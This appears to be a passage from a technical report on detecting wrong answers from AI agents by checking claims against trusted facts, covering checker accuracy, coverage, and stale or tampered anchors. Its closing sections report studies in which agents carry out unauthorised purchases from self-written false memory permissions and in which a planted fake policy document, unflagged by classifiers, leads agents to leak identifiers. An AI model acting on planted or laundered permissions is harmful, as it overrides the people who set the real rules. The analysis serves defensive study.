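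Checkers with similar average accuracy can make different mistakes. GauntletScore combines the verdicts of three models, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers. Readers A and B are decision models. Used alone, Reader A accepted 89.1 percent of supported claims and rejected 66.6 percent of unsupported ones. Reader B's figures were 88.4 and 66.3 percent, so both readers accepted about a third of the unsupported claims. Reader C is a general language model, which Hobbs and Hinson ran on a sample of 2,992 claims. It accepted 79.7 percent of supported claims and rejected 79.5 percent of unsupported ones.

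The benchmark has no separate label for contradictions, so none of these figures measures how often they are detected. Rao and colleagues trained their classifier on the same two labels, reasoning that outright refutation is rare in this kind of data. When the classifier rejects a claim, an operator therefore can't tell whether the document contradicts it.

### Requiring two readers to agree

GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two readers agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson chose this rule because false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. GauntletScore consults Reader C unless Readers A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence. On the 2,992-claim sample, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than Reader C did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

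Failing a claim only when two models both reject it could in theory remove far more false alarms than it does in practice. If each model caught 80 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 20 percent of correct claims, and their mistakes were independent, both would catch 64 percent of errors and wrongly flag only 4 percent of correct claims. Real models make too many of the same mistakes to achieve this. Do Rosario and Atef ran Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and their published counts show how the rule would perform with those two models.

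| Who must reject the claim | Unsupported claims missed (of 198) | Supported claims rejected (of 297) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 46 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 79 |
| Both | 50 | 42 |

The two models wrongly rejected 42 of the same supported claims, but the overlap would have been only about 14 if their mistakes had been independent. Adding Jev to Astra would nearly halve Astra's wrong rejections but miss 22 more errors. Adding Astra to Jev would remove 12 wrong rejections and miss only four more errors, but Astra, the more expensive model, would have to check every claim that Jev rejected.

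The same experiment shows why balanced accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a checker. Jev and Astra were statistically tied, at 73.3 and 73.8 percent, but Jev passed 23 percent of the unsupported claims and Astra passed 14 percent.

### When an agent picks one item and describes another

A shopping agent may compare several products, choose one, and then describe it using details of another. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studies this kind of error. The paper uses "anchor" to mean the item the agent has chosen, whereas elsewhere in this report it means a trusted fact. The trusted evidence in the paper's experiments is what the agent saw about the chosen item while searching.

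They tested several verifiers on 274 claims by shopping agents, of which 156 were phantom merges and 118 were correct.

| Verifier | Phantom merges caught | Correct claims wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-MNLI | 84% | 40% |
| Language model that must cite evidence or drop the claim | 79% | 21% |
| Language model, source-agnostic | 63% | 11% |
| Language model, anchor-only | 59% | 15% |

DeBERTa-MNLI caught the most errors but would have deleted two of every five correct claims. The anchor-only model, which judges a claim against the chosen item's evidence, did slightly worse on both measures than the version that doesn't distinguish between items. The difference is about six phantom merges and five correct claims, so it may be due to chance.

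Many phantom merges are unsupported but not contradicted. Suppose a customer asks for a waterproof jacket, and the agent picks one whose listing doesn't mention rain and calls it waterproof. Errors like this, in which the agent turns a customer's request into a product feature, made up 63 percent of the phantom merges that Zhu and colleagues found in shopping runs by their main agent, Qwen3-32B. A check that looks only for contradictions would return no verdict on the jacket. To catch such claims, a shop needs a stricter rule that lets the agent mention only product features the listing supports. That rule would also flag true features missing from the listing.

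### Negation, numbers, hedges and long documents

Some checkers rely too heavily on shared words. "The shop accepts opened headphones after 14 days" has nearly the same words as "The shop does not accept opened headphones after 14 days", but the opposite meaning. Rao and colleagues found that mistakes about negation or time made up about a third of their classifier's errors on scientific claims. When they trained it with rewards for correct verdicts instead of on worked explanations, it often accepted claims because they repeated phrases from the document.

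Arithmetic is harder still for small classifiers. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right result and half with a plausible wrong one. MiniCheck-7B, an established classifier, judged 51.3 percent correctly, barely better than guessing. Their own classifier scored 52.2 percent, or 61.0 percent after extra training on scientific and arithmetic claims. A detector should therefore leave calculations with dates and prices to ordinary code.

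A detector needs a rule for wrong answers that are hedged. In *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, the judging rules don't excuse a wrong answer because it includes "likely" or "typically". The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, instead classed a wrong answer given with uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. The stricter *MISHAP-Bench* rule suits a shop, because a customer who reads "I think you have 60 days" may well wait 50 days and miss the real deadline. The detector should return no verdict on a vague answer such as "You have a few weeks", which is compatible with both 14 and 30 days.

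The anchor can contain a hedge too. The official guidance in an example from Casey and colleagues was that a cap on benefits may apply to a couple if one partner is under the pension age. A woman asked whether the cap affected her, since her husband was a pensioner, and the system answered no. One human grader marked this answer correct, another incorrect and a third irrelevant. The researchers concluded that the grader who marked it correct had misread the guidance. Because of the word "may", the guidance does not establish that the cap applies to her, but it does rule out the system's reasoning that a pensioner husband is enough to exempt her.

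Checkers also do worse on long documents. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2 percent for documents under 200 words and 74.7 percent for those of 800 words or more, though the longer documents come from a different mix of collections and may be harder for other reasons. The worst case was a long news article paired with a mostly correct summary of several sentences. Reader A flagged 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore flagged 33, partly because GauntletScore checked one sentence at a time. This is another reason to check a reply claim by claim and to compare each claim only with the relevant rule and its exceptions.

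### Verdicts that change on repetition

A language model can change its verdict on the same two texts, just as the agent can change its answer to a repeated question. If the model answers "contradiction" with probability p each time, independently, two checks disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

This is 50 percent when p = 0.5, 18 percent when p = 0.9 and about 2 percent when p = 0.99. Even at p = 0.9, ten checks are unanimous only 35 percent of the time.

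Wang tested the formula in *TOKI* by having a language model repeatedly judge conflicts between stored facts. Across 30 test cases, the measured rate of disagreement differed from the formula's prediction by 1.7 percentage points on average. The model always gave the same verdict in 17 of the cases, so all the disagreement came from the other 13.

Wang's remedy is to log the first verdict with the exact inputs, prompt, model version and settings. Later checks of the same case reuse the logged verdict instead of asking the model again. With the log, none of 245 pairs of verdicts disagreed, while five versions without it had average disagreement rates of 17 to 20 percent. If the shop edits its policy, the inputs no longer match the log entry, so the model judges the case again.

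Logging keeps verdicts consistent even when they are wrong. If the model correctly finds a contradiction 80 percent of the time, the log will preserve a wrong verdict the other 20 percent of the time. Taking the majority of three checks would reduce that to about 10 percent. But if the model is right only 30 percent of the time, a majority vote lowers that to about 22 percent, because voting strengthens whichever verdict the model tends to give.

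Decision models' results can also vary between runs. Two runs of Jev on the same 495 claims gave balanced accuracies of 72.4 and 73.3 percent, a bigger difference than the one between Jev and GPT-6 Astra.

### Fixed rules or language models

Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules in ordinary code, give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run. When one makes a mistake, a programmer can find and correct the rule responsible. When a language model makes a mistake, it is often unclear whether it misinterpreted the anchor, misinterpreted the claim or relied on information from its training.

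Defenders of language models reply that fixed rules work badly on ordinary prose. Valjakka and colleagues tested ROUGE-L, which scores how much wording two texts share in the same order. Even with the cut-off that best fitted the human labels, it missed 197 of the 401 wrong answers. On LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore's rule for comparing the numbers in a claim with those in its source rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. That is just under half a percent of each group, so the rule was no more likely to reject an unsupported claim than a supported one.

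The case for language models is that they can recognise "two weeks" as 14 days and headphones as electronics without anyone writing a rule. Advocates of fixed rules can answer that the models' verdicts are unstable and that a second model often repeats the first one's mistakes. Language models also tend to accept an agent's confident report of success, as the previous section described. ROUGE-L and the number rule failed because they compared raw text, so their failures don't count against comparing two values once it is known what each value refers to.

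These are reasons to divide the work, as Amazon's service does, between a language model that interprets the reply and a program that compares the result with the policy. Some rules, such as "We may refuse items that show signs of heavy use," are too vague for the program to check. If the agent tells a customer that the shop will take back scratched headphones, only a language model or a person can judge whether that contradicts the policy.

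## Which wrong answers are caught, and what no verdict means

A detector can miss wrong answers even if every anchor is true and every comparison is sound, because staff write down only the rules they have needed so far and customers ask about other things too. This section assumes the stored facts are correct but incomplete, and the next covers false facts. How many errors the detector catches then depends on how many wrong answers it can check and how well it checks them.

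### Recall and precision

The error rate e is the share of all answers that are wrong. Coverage is the share of answers for which the detector finds an applicable anchor. It can differ between wrong and correct answers, so we write c₁ for coverage of wrong answers and c₀ for coverage of correct ones. The catch rate s is the share of covered wrong answers that raise an alarm, and f is the false-alarm rate.

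A wrong answer raises an alarm only if the detector finds an anchor and then recognises the contradiction. Therefore

recall = c₁ × s.

Out of N answers, the detector raises N·e·c₁·s true alarms and N·(1 − e)·c₀·f false ones, which gives

precision = e·c₁·s ÷ (e·c₁·s + (1 − e)·c₀·f).

Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers, each containing a single claim, and 500 of them are wrong. The detector finds an anchor for 40 percent of both the wrong and the correct answers, so it checks 200 wrong answers and 3,800 correct ones. The table compares a text checker that catches 67 percent of errors and wrongly flags 11 percent of correct answers with an exact check that catches 95 percent of errors and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of correct answers.

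| | Text checker | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 134 | 190 |
| False alarms | 418 | 19 |
| Precision | 24% | 91% |
| Recall | 27% | 38% |

Three in four of the text checker's alarms are false, although it judges most answers correctly. The reason is easier to see from the ratio of true to false alarms:

true ÷ false = e/(1 − e) × c₁/c₀ × s/f.

With 19 correct answers for every wrong one, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate for true alarms to outnumber false ones. The text checker's catch rate is only 6 times its false-alarm rate, while the exact check's is 190 times. Precision falls as the agent improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch. If only 1 percent of answers were wrong, precision would fall to 6 percent for the text checker and 66 percent for the exact check.

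The exact check's rates are invented. The text checker's rates are roughly those Hobbs and Hinson measured for two decision models on LLM-AggreFact. They only illustrate the calculation, because that benchmark tests whether claims are supported, and the rates for contradictions could be quite different.

These rates also vary with the material. In a collection of news summaries, one of the two models caught 33 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 2 percent of supported ones. In another collection, it caught 89 percent and wrongly rejected 29 percent. In the example above, the first pair of rates would give a precision of 49 percent and a recall of 13 percent, and the second pair would give a precision of 14 percent and a recall of 36 percent.

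Coverage limits recall. Even a perfect comparison would catch only 10 more errors than the exact check, while extending coverage from 40 to 50 percent of wrong answers would let the exact check catch about 48 more.

But exact checks usually settle fewer cases than text checkers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested both kinds on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A strict rule-based checker confirmed about a third of the claims that human annotators could trace to the evidence, while Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 97 percent of such claims in a held-out set. These figures measure how often good claims are confirmed, rather than how often bad ones are caught, but they suggest how much an exact method can leave undecided. If the exact check in the example could settle only a third of the covered answers, its recall would be 13 percent, half that of the text checker. Using it for that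 third and the text checker for the rest would give a recall of 31 percent and a precision of 35 percent.

### What the unchecked answers contain

With the text checker, the 10,000 answers divide as follows.

| Outcome | Answers | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 552 | 134 | 24% |
| Agrees | 3,448 | 66 | 1.9% |
| No verdict | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |

An "agrees" verdict lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 5 percent to about 2 percent, while "no verdict" leaves it at 5 percent. An operator who counts both as passes will report that 94 percent of answers passed, even though the detector checked only 40 percent of them.

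A real audit had a much larger share of undecided answers. For *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) collected 3,129 car recommendations that seven language models had given to people who had specified a drivetrain or transmission. They compared each car with government fuel-economy records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed 34 conflicts and found 356 recommendations that met the requirement. The other 2,739, or 88 percent, stayed unresolved or fell into separate categories. Often the model had not identified the car precisely enough, or the records didn't cover the version sold in the customer's country.

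The conflict rate is 1.1 percent of all answers but 8.7 percent of those that could be judged. Neither figure is the true error rate, because the answers that could be judged are not a random sample. The audit found no conflicts for GPT-5, but only 80 of that model's 447 answers could be judged. Hallak and colleagues therefore treat the number of conflicts as a minimum and warn that finding none doesn't mean the advice is free of errors.

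Coverage was far higher in the smaller audit of headphones, which checked only the connection type. It confirmed 795 of 924 answers, found no conflicts and left 129 undecided. A single coverage figure for a whole shop would hide differences like this.

### Wrong answers that contradict nothing

Adding facts to the store catches some of the missed errors, but others would remain however many facts the shop added.

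| Kind of miss | What the agent tells the customer | Why there is no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Return shipping is free | The shop has not recorded who pays |
| Wrong conclusion from true facts | This blender has a 600-watt motor, so it will crush ice | The product record gives only the wattage |
| Omission | Post the headphones within 14 days | The deadline is right, but the agent left out the form she must enclose |
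| Bad advice | Buy this blender (to someone who needs a quiet one) | Everything the agent wrote about the blender is true |
| Vague answer | Refunds come through fairly quickly | The answer fits almost any number of days |
| False but consistent | Your parcel is late because of a storm | The tracking record shows the delay but no cause |

A wrong conclusion can look well supported because the facts before it are correct. The detector finds that the wattage agrees with the product record, and someone summarizing the result carelessly may apply it to the whole sentence. Hallak and colleagues describe a similar error in car advice. A customer mentions harsh winters, and the model treats all-wheel drive as a firm requirement, although the customer never asked for it and the requirement doesn't follow from the winters.

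The detector can miss omissions because it starts from the claims in the answer, and a missing statement produces no claim. Omissions can make up a large share of errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 clinical notes that three commercial AI products wrote from the same 142 consultations. Omissions made up 23 percent of the verified errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits.

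Much of that difference may come from how strictly each audit counted. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing model's instructions, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9 to 79 percent. But even by the lower count, a claim-by-claim detector would have nothing to compare for 23 percent of the errors.

Additions are easier to catch. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. A detector would flag these errors if it had a record of the consultation type and a rule that nobody can be examined by telephone.

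A shop can detect some omissions by storing rules about what replies must include, for example that any reply approving a return must mention the form. But someone has to think of each requirement in advance.

When an agent gives advice, people may disagree about which answers are wrong. In one of Hallak and colleagues' examples, a parent needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000 and would prefer low running costs. Recommending a five-seat car is a clear error that a check against a product database can catch. Choosing between suitable minivans involves trade-offs that stored facts can't settle.

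Models can also choose badly without making a false statement. In a separate test, each model had to pick the product that matched a shopping query from four options, three of which people had labeled irrelevant. Claude missed the right product in 26 percent of 500 queries and GPT-5 in 30 percent, though shortened product titles and faulty labels may explain some of the misses. A detector that checked only the description of the chosen product could have found no errors.

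Vague answers may be harmless, but they let an agent avoid detection. If a customer asks for a manual gearbox and the agent recommends a car sold in both manual and automatic versions, the detector can't check whether the advice meets her request. Asking the agent to name the exact version would make the answer checkable and more useful to her.

### The consistent lie

False statements that fit everything in the store are the hardest to catch. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a supply-chain system in which companies publish signed claims about the goods they handle. Observers search for pairs of claims that cannot both be true, such as two that place the same batch in different locations at the same time. If a supplier invents goods but keeps its records consistent with one another, the system will find no contradiction.

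More checking doesn't help. Each observer in Cochinescu's system compares a random sample of the claims. If one observer finds a given contradiction with probability p, then h independent observers find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ʰ.

In a simulation, one observer found 50 percent of the contradictions, three found 86 percent and eight found all of them. But a consistent lie contains no contradiction, so p is 0 and the formula gives 0 for any number of observers. Similarly, a shop could run ten checkers on the claim about the storm without learning whether it is true, because the tracking record gives no cause. The shop would need a new source, such as the carrier's incident reports.

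An AI agent can produce an error like this without intending to deceive anyone. A language model that has read the tracking record is likely to invent an explanation that fits it. The more of the store the agent reads before answering, the more its remaining errors will tend to be ones that a check against the store can't catch.

### When a missing record counts as evidence

Suppose the agent tells a customer that she ordered a kettle on 3 May, and the order table contains no such order. The missing order contradicts the agent's answer only if the table is complete, as with the list of accepted payment cards.

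Under the closed-world assumption, a database contains every relevant record, so anything missing from it is false, whereas the open-world assumption allows for missing records, so a fact's absence doesn't show that it is false. Fan and Geerts (2010) argue in *Relative Information Completeness* that neither assumption suits a typical business. A company may keep a complete, carefully maintained list of its employees or products, known as master data, while its other databases have gaps.

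Their theory defines when an incomplete database is still complete enough to answer a particular question. Let Dₘ be the master data and D another database. Rules of the form

q(D) ⊆ p(Dₘ)

require that certain records in D also appear in the master data. D is complete for a question Q, relative to the master data, if

Q(D′) = Q(D)

for every larger database D′ that contains D and obeys the rules. In other words, no permitted addition could change the answer.

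In one example, a company has a master list of all its domestic customers and a separate table showing which employee supports which customer. The table may have gaps. Someone asks which New Jersey customers with area code 908 a certain employee supports. If the table links that employee to every such customer on the master list, the answer is complete because no one is left to add. If the question also covers foreign customers, for whom there is no master list, the answer may be incomplete. But if a rule limits each employee to k customers and the table shows k for this employee, the answer is complete even with foreign customers included.

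An error detector can apply this definition to Q, the question that the agent's claim answers. If the store is complete for Q and the claimed value isn't in the store's answer, the claim contradicts the store. If the store isn't complete for Q, the detector gives no verdict when the value is missing. The single-value condition from the section on exact comparison is the case k = 1. For example, a parcel has one delivery date, so once the store contains a date, it is complete for that question and any other date contradicts it.

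The same table can be complete for one question and not for another. *On the Data Complexity of Relative Information Completeness*, by Cao, Deng and colleagues, uses Amazon's product table as an example. Kindle is Amazon's own brand, so the table can be complete for questions about Kindles. It may not contain every Nook, a rival e-reader. If an agent describes a Kindle model that isn't in the table, the detector can raise an alarm, but it should return no verdict on an unlisted Nook.

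Fan and Geerts prove that no algorithm can decide completeness in every case if the questions are written in a sufficiently expressive query language. Cao and colleagues show that the check is manageable for simple questions that filter and combine records, if the questions and rules are fixed in advance. A detector often meets these conditions because it asks the same few questions about different customers, such as whether an order exists or when a parcel arrived.

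A simpler method is to have someone declare which parts of a table are complete. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) gives the example of a school database for the province of Bolzano in Italy. Its managers know that it lists every primary school in the district of Merano and every pupil at those schools. Questions about primary pupils in Merano therefore have complete answers. A question about which pupils are learning languages may have an incomplete answer, because the records may omit some pupils who are learning languages other than English.

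A declaration for the shop might state that the order table contains all website orders more than ten minutes old. But if the customer may have bought the kettle in a physical store whose sales go into another system, the missing order no longer contradicts the agent's answer.

Some claims are wrong only if something did *not* happen, and checking these also requires a complete record. In Cochinescu's supply chains, a company might report that a batch is in poor condition and later report that it is in good condition. The change looks suspicious, but an authorised treatment between the reports could explain it. An observer who sees only some of the records can't rule that out, so the system doesn't blame the company.

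### Why coverage is probably lowest where errors are most common

The 10,000-answer example assumed the same coverage for wrong and correct answers. In practice, coverage of wrong answers is probably lower. If the shop's agent looks up the policy before replying, it will usually be right when the policy answers the question. When the policy has no answer, the agent may guess wrong, and the detector has nothing to check the guess against.

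Suppose the agent is wrong 2 percent of the time when the store contains the relevant fact and 7 percent of the time when it doesn't. It then makes 80 errors in the 4,000 covered answers and 420 in the 6,000 uncovered ones. There are still 500 errors in total and coverage is still 40 percent, but the detector now covers only 16 percent of the wrong answers, and the exact check's recall falls from 38 to 15 percent. "No verdict" also becomes a mild warning, because 7 percent of those answers are wrong, compared with 5 percent of all answers.

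Research on general knowledge offers some support for this pattern. Earlier studies reviewed in *PhantomBench* (2026) found that language models fabricate more about concepts that are rare in their training data. According to the paper, reliable facts for checking such answers are often unavailable. *PhantomBench* therefore asks models about concepts that don't exist, since any confident description of one must be false.

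*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) also found that models were more accurate about popular subjects. In Chinese, Llama and Qwen models were about twice as accurate on popular subjects as on rare ones, but the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. All the models scored lower in Chinese than in English. According to the paper, this is partly because Chinese Wikipedia has limited material, which also made the checking less reliable.

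The clearest figures on coverage come from *LLMpedia*, in which GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia articles from memory. The model started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links in its own articles. A checker compared a sample of claims from articles at several link distances from the first one with Wikipedia.

| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unverifiable |
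|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Coverage fell sharply as the subjects became more obscure, but the share of refuted claims did not rise. The paper concludes that the model was making more claims that the evidence couldn't check, not more false ones. The table is equally compatible with a rising number of errors among the unverifiable claims, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention. Some of the unverified claims were true. In an article about a computational linguistics conference, six of ten claims couldn't be verified against Wikipedia, but a wider set of websites supported five of those six.

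These studies concern models that answer from memory, whereas a shop's agent usually has documents to consult. *WildHallucinations* (2024) found that models without web access did worse on rarer subjects, while those with retrieval were less affected. But retrieval can't help when nobody has written the relevant rule, which is most likely with new products and unusual requests.

Other factors can make the fact store more likely to cover wrong answers. An agent can misread a policy that the store covers well, as when it applies the general returns rule to opened headphones. If staff write a new rule whenever a customer complains, coverage will grow where errors have already appeared. An operator therefore has to measure coverage separately for wrong and correct answers, which requires some graded answers.

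### How a failed lookup passes for agreement

A simple detector might collect every contradiction it finds in a list and approve the answer if the list is empty. The list will be empty if the answer agrees with the policy, but also if no rule applies, the search used the wrong words, or the policy server was down.

Older data-cleaning systems have the same ambiguity. In *Towards Certain Fixes with Editing Rules and Master Data*, Fan, Li and colleagues correct customer and supplier records by comparing them with master data. If a record's postcode matches a master record, for example, a rule can copy the correct city and street from the master record. If nothing matches, the rule leaves the record unchanged, as it does for Mary Burn, a supplier in their example who matches neither of the two master records. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell whether the system had confirmed her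 details or had never checked them.

*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that checks claims against Wikipedia, asked people to review the passages its software had retrieved. In 15.4 percent of cases, they found relevant evidence that the software had missed. Another 5 percent of claims could not be verified in Wikipedia. A detector would return no verdict in either case, but the first calls for a better search and the second for more stored facts.

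In *HalluLens*, the model that made the final judgment sometimes reached the right verdict even when the search had failed, possibly by using its own knowledge. This improves a benchmark score but is a fault in an anchor check, because the verdict appears to rest on a trusted fact when it rests only on the model's memory. A detector can prevent this by requiring every "agrees" verdict to name the anchor and the passage that support it.

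Agents can also keep an unsupported claim when a lookup returns nothing. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested two language models that had tools for checking their claims. One of them, a Qwen model, made an unsupported final claim in 33 of 512 trials. It corrected all 33 claims when it received evidence against them, but changed none when the response contained no information. An operator who sends the detector's results back to the agent should therefore not expect "no verdict" to make the agent more cautious.

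In *Reconstructive Authority Model*, Fernandez (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that take actions such as transferring money. When there is insufficient information, the system must stop, wait or take a more limited action. Fernandez treats this outcome as separate from a refusal because cryptographic checks can prove that the data an agent used is genuine, but not that it includes everything relevant to the decision. A shop with 60 percent of its answers unchecked could hardly withhold them all, but it could apply this rule to refunds above a certain amount.

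With a closed-world check, a failed lookup causes the opposite error. If the order database times out and the detector treats the empty response as proof that no order exists, it will raise a false alarm about every order the agent mentions. The detector has to confirm that the query succeeded before treating a missing record as evidence.

Operators can catch many of these failures by recording why each check ended without a verdict and tracking coverage alongside alarms. In the example, the exact check raises 209 alarms per 10,000 answers. If its search breaks, alarms drop to zero, which looks like an improvement in the agent. But coverage also drops from 40 percent to zero, which shows that the detector has stopped checking.

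## When the trusted fact is wrong, out of date or tampered with

A wrong anchor doesn't show up as a drop in coverage, as a broken search does, because the detector still finds a rule, compares it with the answer and returns a definite verdict.

### What a disagreement shows

If the detector has found the right anchor and compared it correctly with the answer, a contradiction shows only that at least one of the two is wrong. Which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each kind of error occurs.

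Let e be the share of covered answers that are wrong, and a the share of comparisons that use a wrong anchor. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that only the answer is wrong is e(1 − a), and the probability that only the anchor is wrong is a(1 − e). When exactly one of them is wrong, the odds that it is the answer are therefore

e(1 − a) to a(1 − e).

The table applies this to 4,000 covered answers. It leaves out the cases where both are wrong, which number two at most.

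| Wrong answers (e) | Wrong anchors (a) | Alarms where only the answer is wrong | Alarms where only the anchor is wrong | Odds that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 198 | 38 | About 5 to 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 40 | 40 | Even |
| 0.5% | 1% | 20 | 40 | About 1 to 2 |

The answer is more likely than the stored fact to be wrong only if e is greater than a. If the shop replaces its agent with a better one and doesn't change the policy file, e falls and a stays the same. Alarms become rarer, but a larger share of them come from errors in the file. In the last row, an operator who always trusted the file over the answer would be wrong two times out of three.

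Even a few wrong anchors reduce precision. The exact check in the previous section had a precision of 91 percent, assuming every anchor was true. If 1 percent of its comparisons used a wrong anchor, about 38 more correct answers would raise alarms, and precision would fall to about 77 percent.

The rate a is the share of comparisons in which the stored fact is wrong. If one rule in a hundred is wrong but a fifth of customers ask about it, a is 20 percent. The rate also varies by the kind of fact. Suppose the agent is wrong 1 percent of the time about both prices and stock levels, and the shop's records are wrong for 0.1 percent of prices and 5 percent of stock levels. When the agent contradicts a recorded price, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the agent is wrong. When it contradicts a recorded stock level, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the record is wrong.

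### When the agent copies the anchor

These odds assume that errors in the agent's answers and in the anchor are independent, as in the error-independence condition for checkers. A shop's agent often doesn't meet this condition because it reads the policy file before it replies.

In the extreme case, the agent copies every answer from the same anchor that the detector uses to check it. If 2 percent of the anchors behind 4,000 covered answers are wrong, the agent gives 80 wrong answers and the detector marks them all as "agrees". The detector would raise no alarms even if half of the anchors were wrong, because the check measures whether the agent's answers match the store, not whether they are true.

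Suppose a more realistic agent misreads the file 1 percent of the time, and each misreading produces a wrong answer. The detector raises 40 alarms, all justified, but the agent has given about 119 wrong answers, so recall is only 34 percent. An operator who reviewed every alarm by hand would conclude that the detector was working perfectly and would learn nothing about the other 79 errors.

The same false rule can therefore make the detector flag a correct answer that the agent learned elsewhere, or accept a wrong answer that the agent based on the rule.

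### Records that were true when written

The simplest way for a trusted fact to become wrong is for the world to change without anyone updating the record. In the StaleBench tests, the store contained the current version of each fact, so a better search could find it. When nobody has updated the record, the store has only the old version, so even a better search can't find the current one.

A record about one thing can also become false when something else changes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that publish software and remember which items have passed a security check, so that they don't have to repeat the check. In one simulated history, the agent checks a library called grouse, which depends on a model signed with a cryptographic key. Everything passes, and the agent records the result. Twenty-two sessions later, the user says that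 the key has been revoked, but doesn't mention grouse. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The agent finds its record that grouse passed and publishes the library, although it would now fail the check.

Every record in the agent's memory was accurate when it was written. The notice mentioned only the key and the request mentioned only the library, so nothing in their text linked the two.

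The researchers measured how often this happens with 2,903 requested items in simulated software, research and manufacturing projects. The agent's memory held facts with no links between them, and the agent was told to reuse what memory established and check only the rest. It published 1.2 percent of the items that had themselves failed, 55 percent of those that directly depended on something that had failed, and 71 percent of those three or more dependency steps away from a failure.

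This is partly because the agent sees only the few records its search retrieves. Among failing items that it judged from memory alone, it published 645 of 657 when the search had returned nothing about the underlying failure, and 199 of 318 when the search had returned a record about it. Retrieving more records therefore helps only to a point. Even when the model that wrote the memory and the agent that read it could both see the whole store, the agent published 25 percent of the items whose failure lay elsewhere.

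A shop's rules can also depend on facts recorded elsewhere. Suppose the policy file says that return shipping is free because a carrier offers it under a contract. When the contract ends, the carrier's notice mentions the contract but not the returns policy. If the shop doesn't update the file and the agent correctly tells a customer that she has to pay, the detector will raise a false alarm.

### Permissions that nobody granted

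A stored permission can also serve as an anchor. Before an agent places an order, a detector can check whether the records allow it. But if the agent maintains those records, they can show permissions that nobody gave or that someone has withdrawn. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, call this authorization laundering. "Endogenous" means the laundering arises from the system's own memory, without an attacker.

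In one example, a manager allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, and later restricts this to lunches. A purchasing system then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent stores this category label in its memory as part of the permission. When the buyer asks for $6,000 of reception refreshments, the order appears to be authorised.

The researchers tested this with simulated company histories in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. One language model, the writer, condensed each history into a memory. A second model, the executor, saw only that memory and decided whether to carry out later requests. The two models tested as executors had made no mistakes when given correct memories.

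When the writer read the whole history at once and stored it as structured records, the executors carried out 0.8 percent of unauthorised requests. When the writer updated its memory one block of history at a time, as a long-running agent would, they carried out 27.7 percent overall and 45.9 percent in finance. If the memory falsely showed a permission, the executors acted on it in 99.0 percent of trials. After the researchers replaced the false memory with a correct one, the executors carried out the unauthorised request in only 1 of 390 trials, so the false memory was the cause.

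In purchasing and finance, false permissions arose mostly when the writers treated someone's restatement of an old permission as a new grant. In cybersecurity, they usually arose when the system failed to save a legitimate change, often because the writer had produced an invalid update, and the old permission remained. The agent's activity log could also mislead the writers. When the researchers fed the log back into the history, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log. A control group that received neutral messages created 4.

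A detector that checked the refreshments order against the agent's memory would mark it "agrees", because the memory contains the same false permission that led the agent to place the order. To catch the error, the detector would need a record that the agent hadn't written, such as the manager's original messages.

### Planted facts

Attackers can also put false facts into a store. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which three agents write financial or medical reports using a shared collection of documents. An attacker who is allowed only to upload documents adds one that looks like an ordinary company policy. The collection doesn't record where each document came from, so the agents treat the fake policy like any other and include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid.

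Software that scans for malicious text was little help. One classifier, trained specifically to recognise attacks on agent memory, flagged nothing at any of the 508 checkpoints, although it caught all ten examples of two older kinds of attack. Two general-purpose classifiers flagged some of the finished reports but almost never flagged the documents. A false policy can escape detection because it need not contain anything that looks like an attack. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent cited the planted document as its authority in its reasoning.

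The researchers then tested three automated methods for finding the cause of a failure on 64 failures that the planted documents had caused. One method attributed all of them to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third was inconclusive every time. The researchers call this the misattribution gap. An organisation that trusts the first method will retrain its model and leave the document in place, so the violations will continue. This is the mistake of assuming that a is zero in the odds above.

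The researchers argue that nobody can tell from the model's behaviour in the session logs whether the memory or the model is at fault. They distinguished the two by removing stored documents one at a time and rerunning the system to see whether the violation disappeared. This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attacks where the test could give an answer, and blamed no document in 14 harmless cases.

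A planted policy reverses an anchor check's verdicts. The check flags reports that leave out the identifiers, because they contradict the planted policy, and passes reports that include them.

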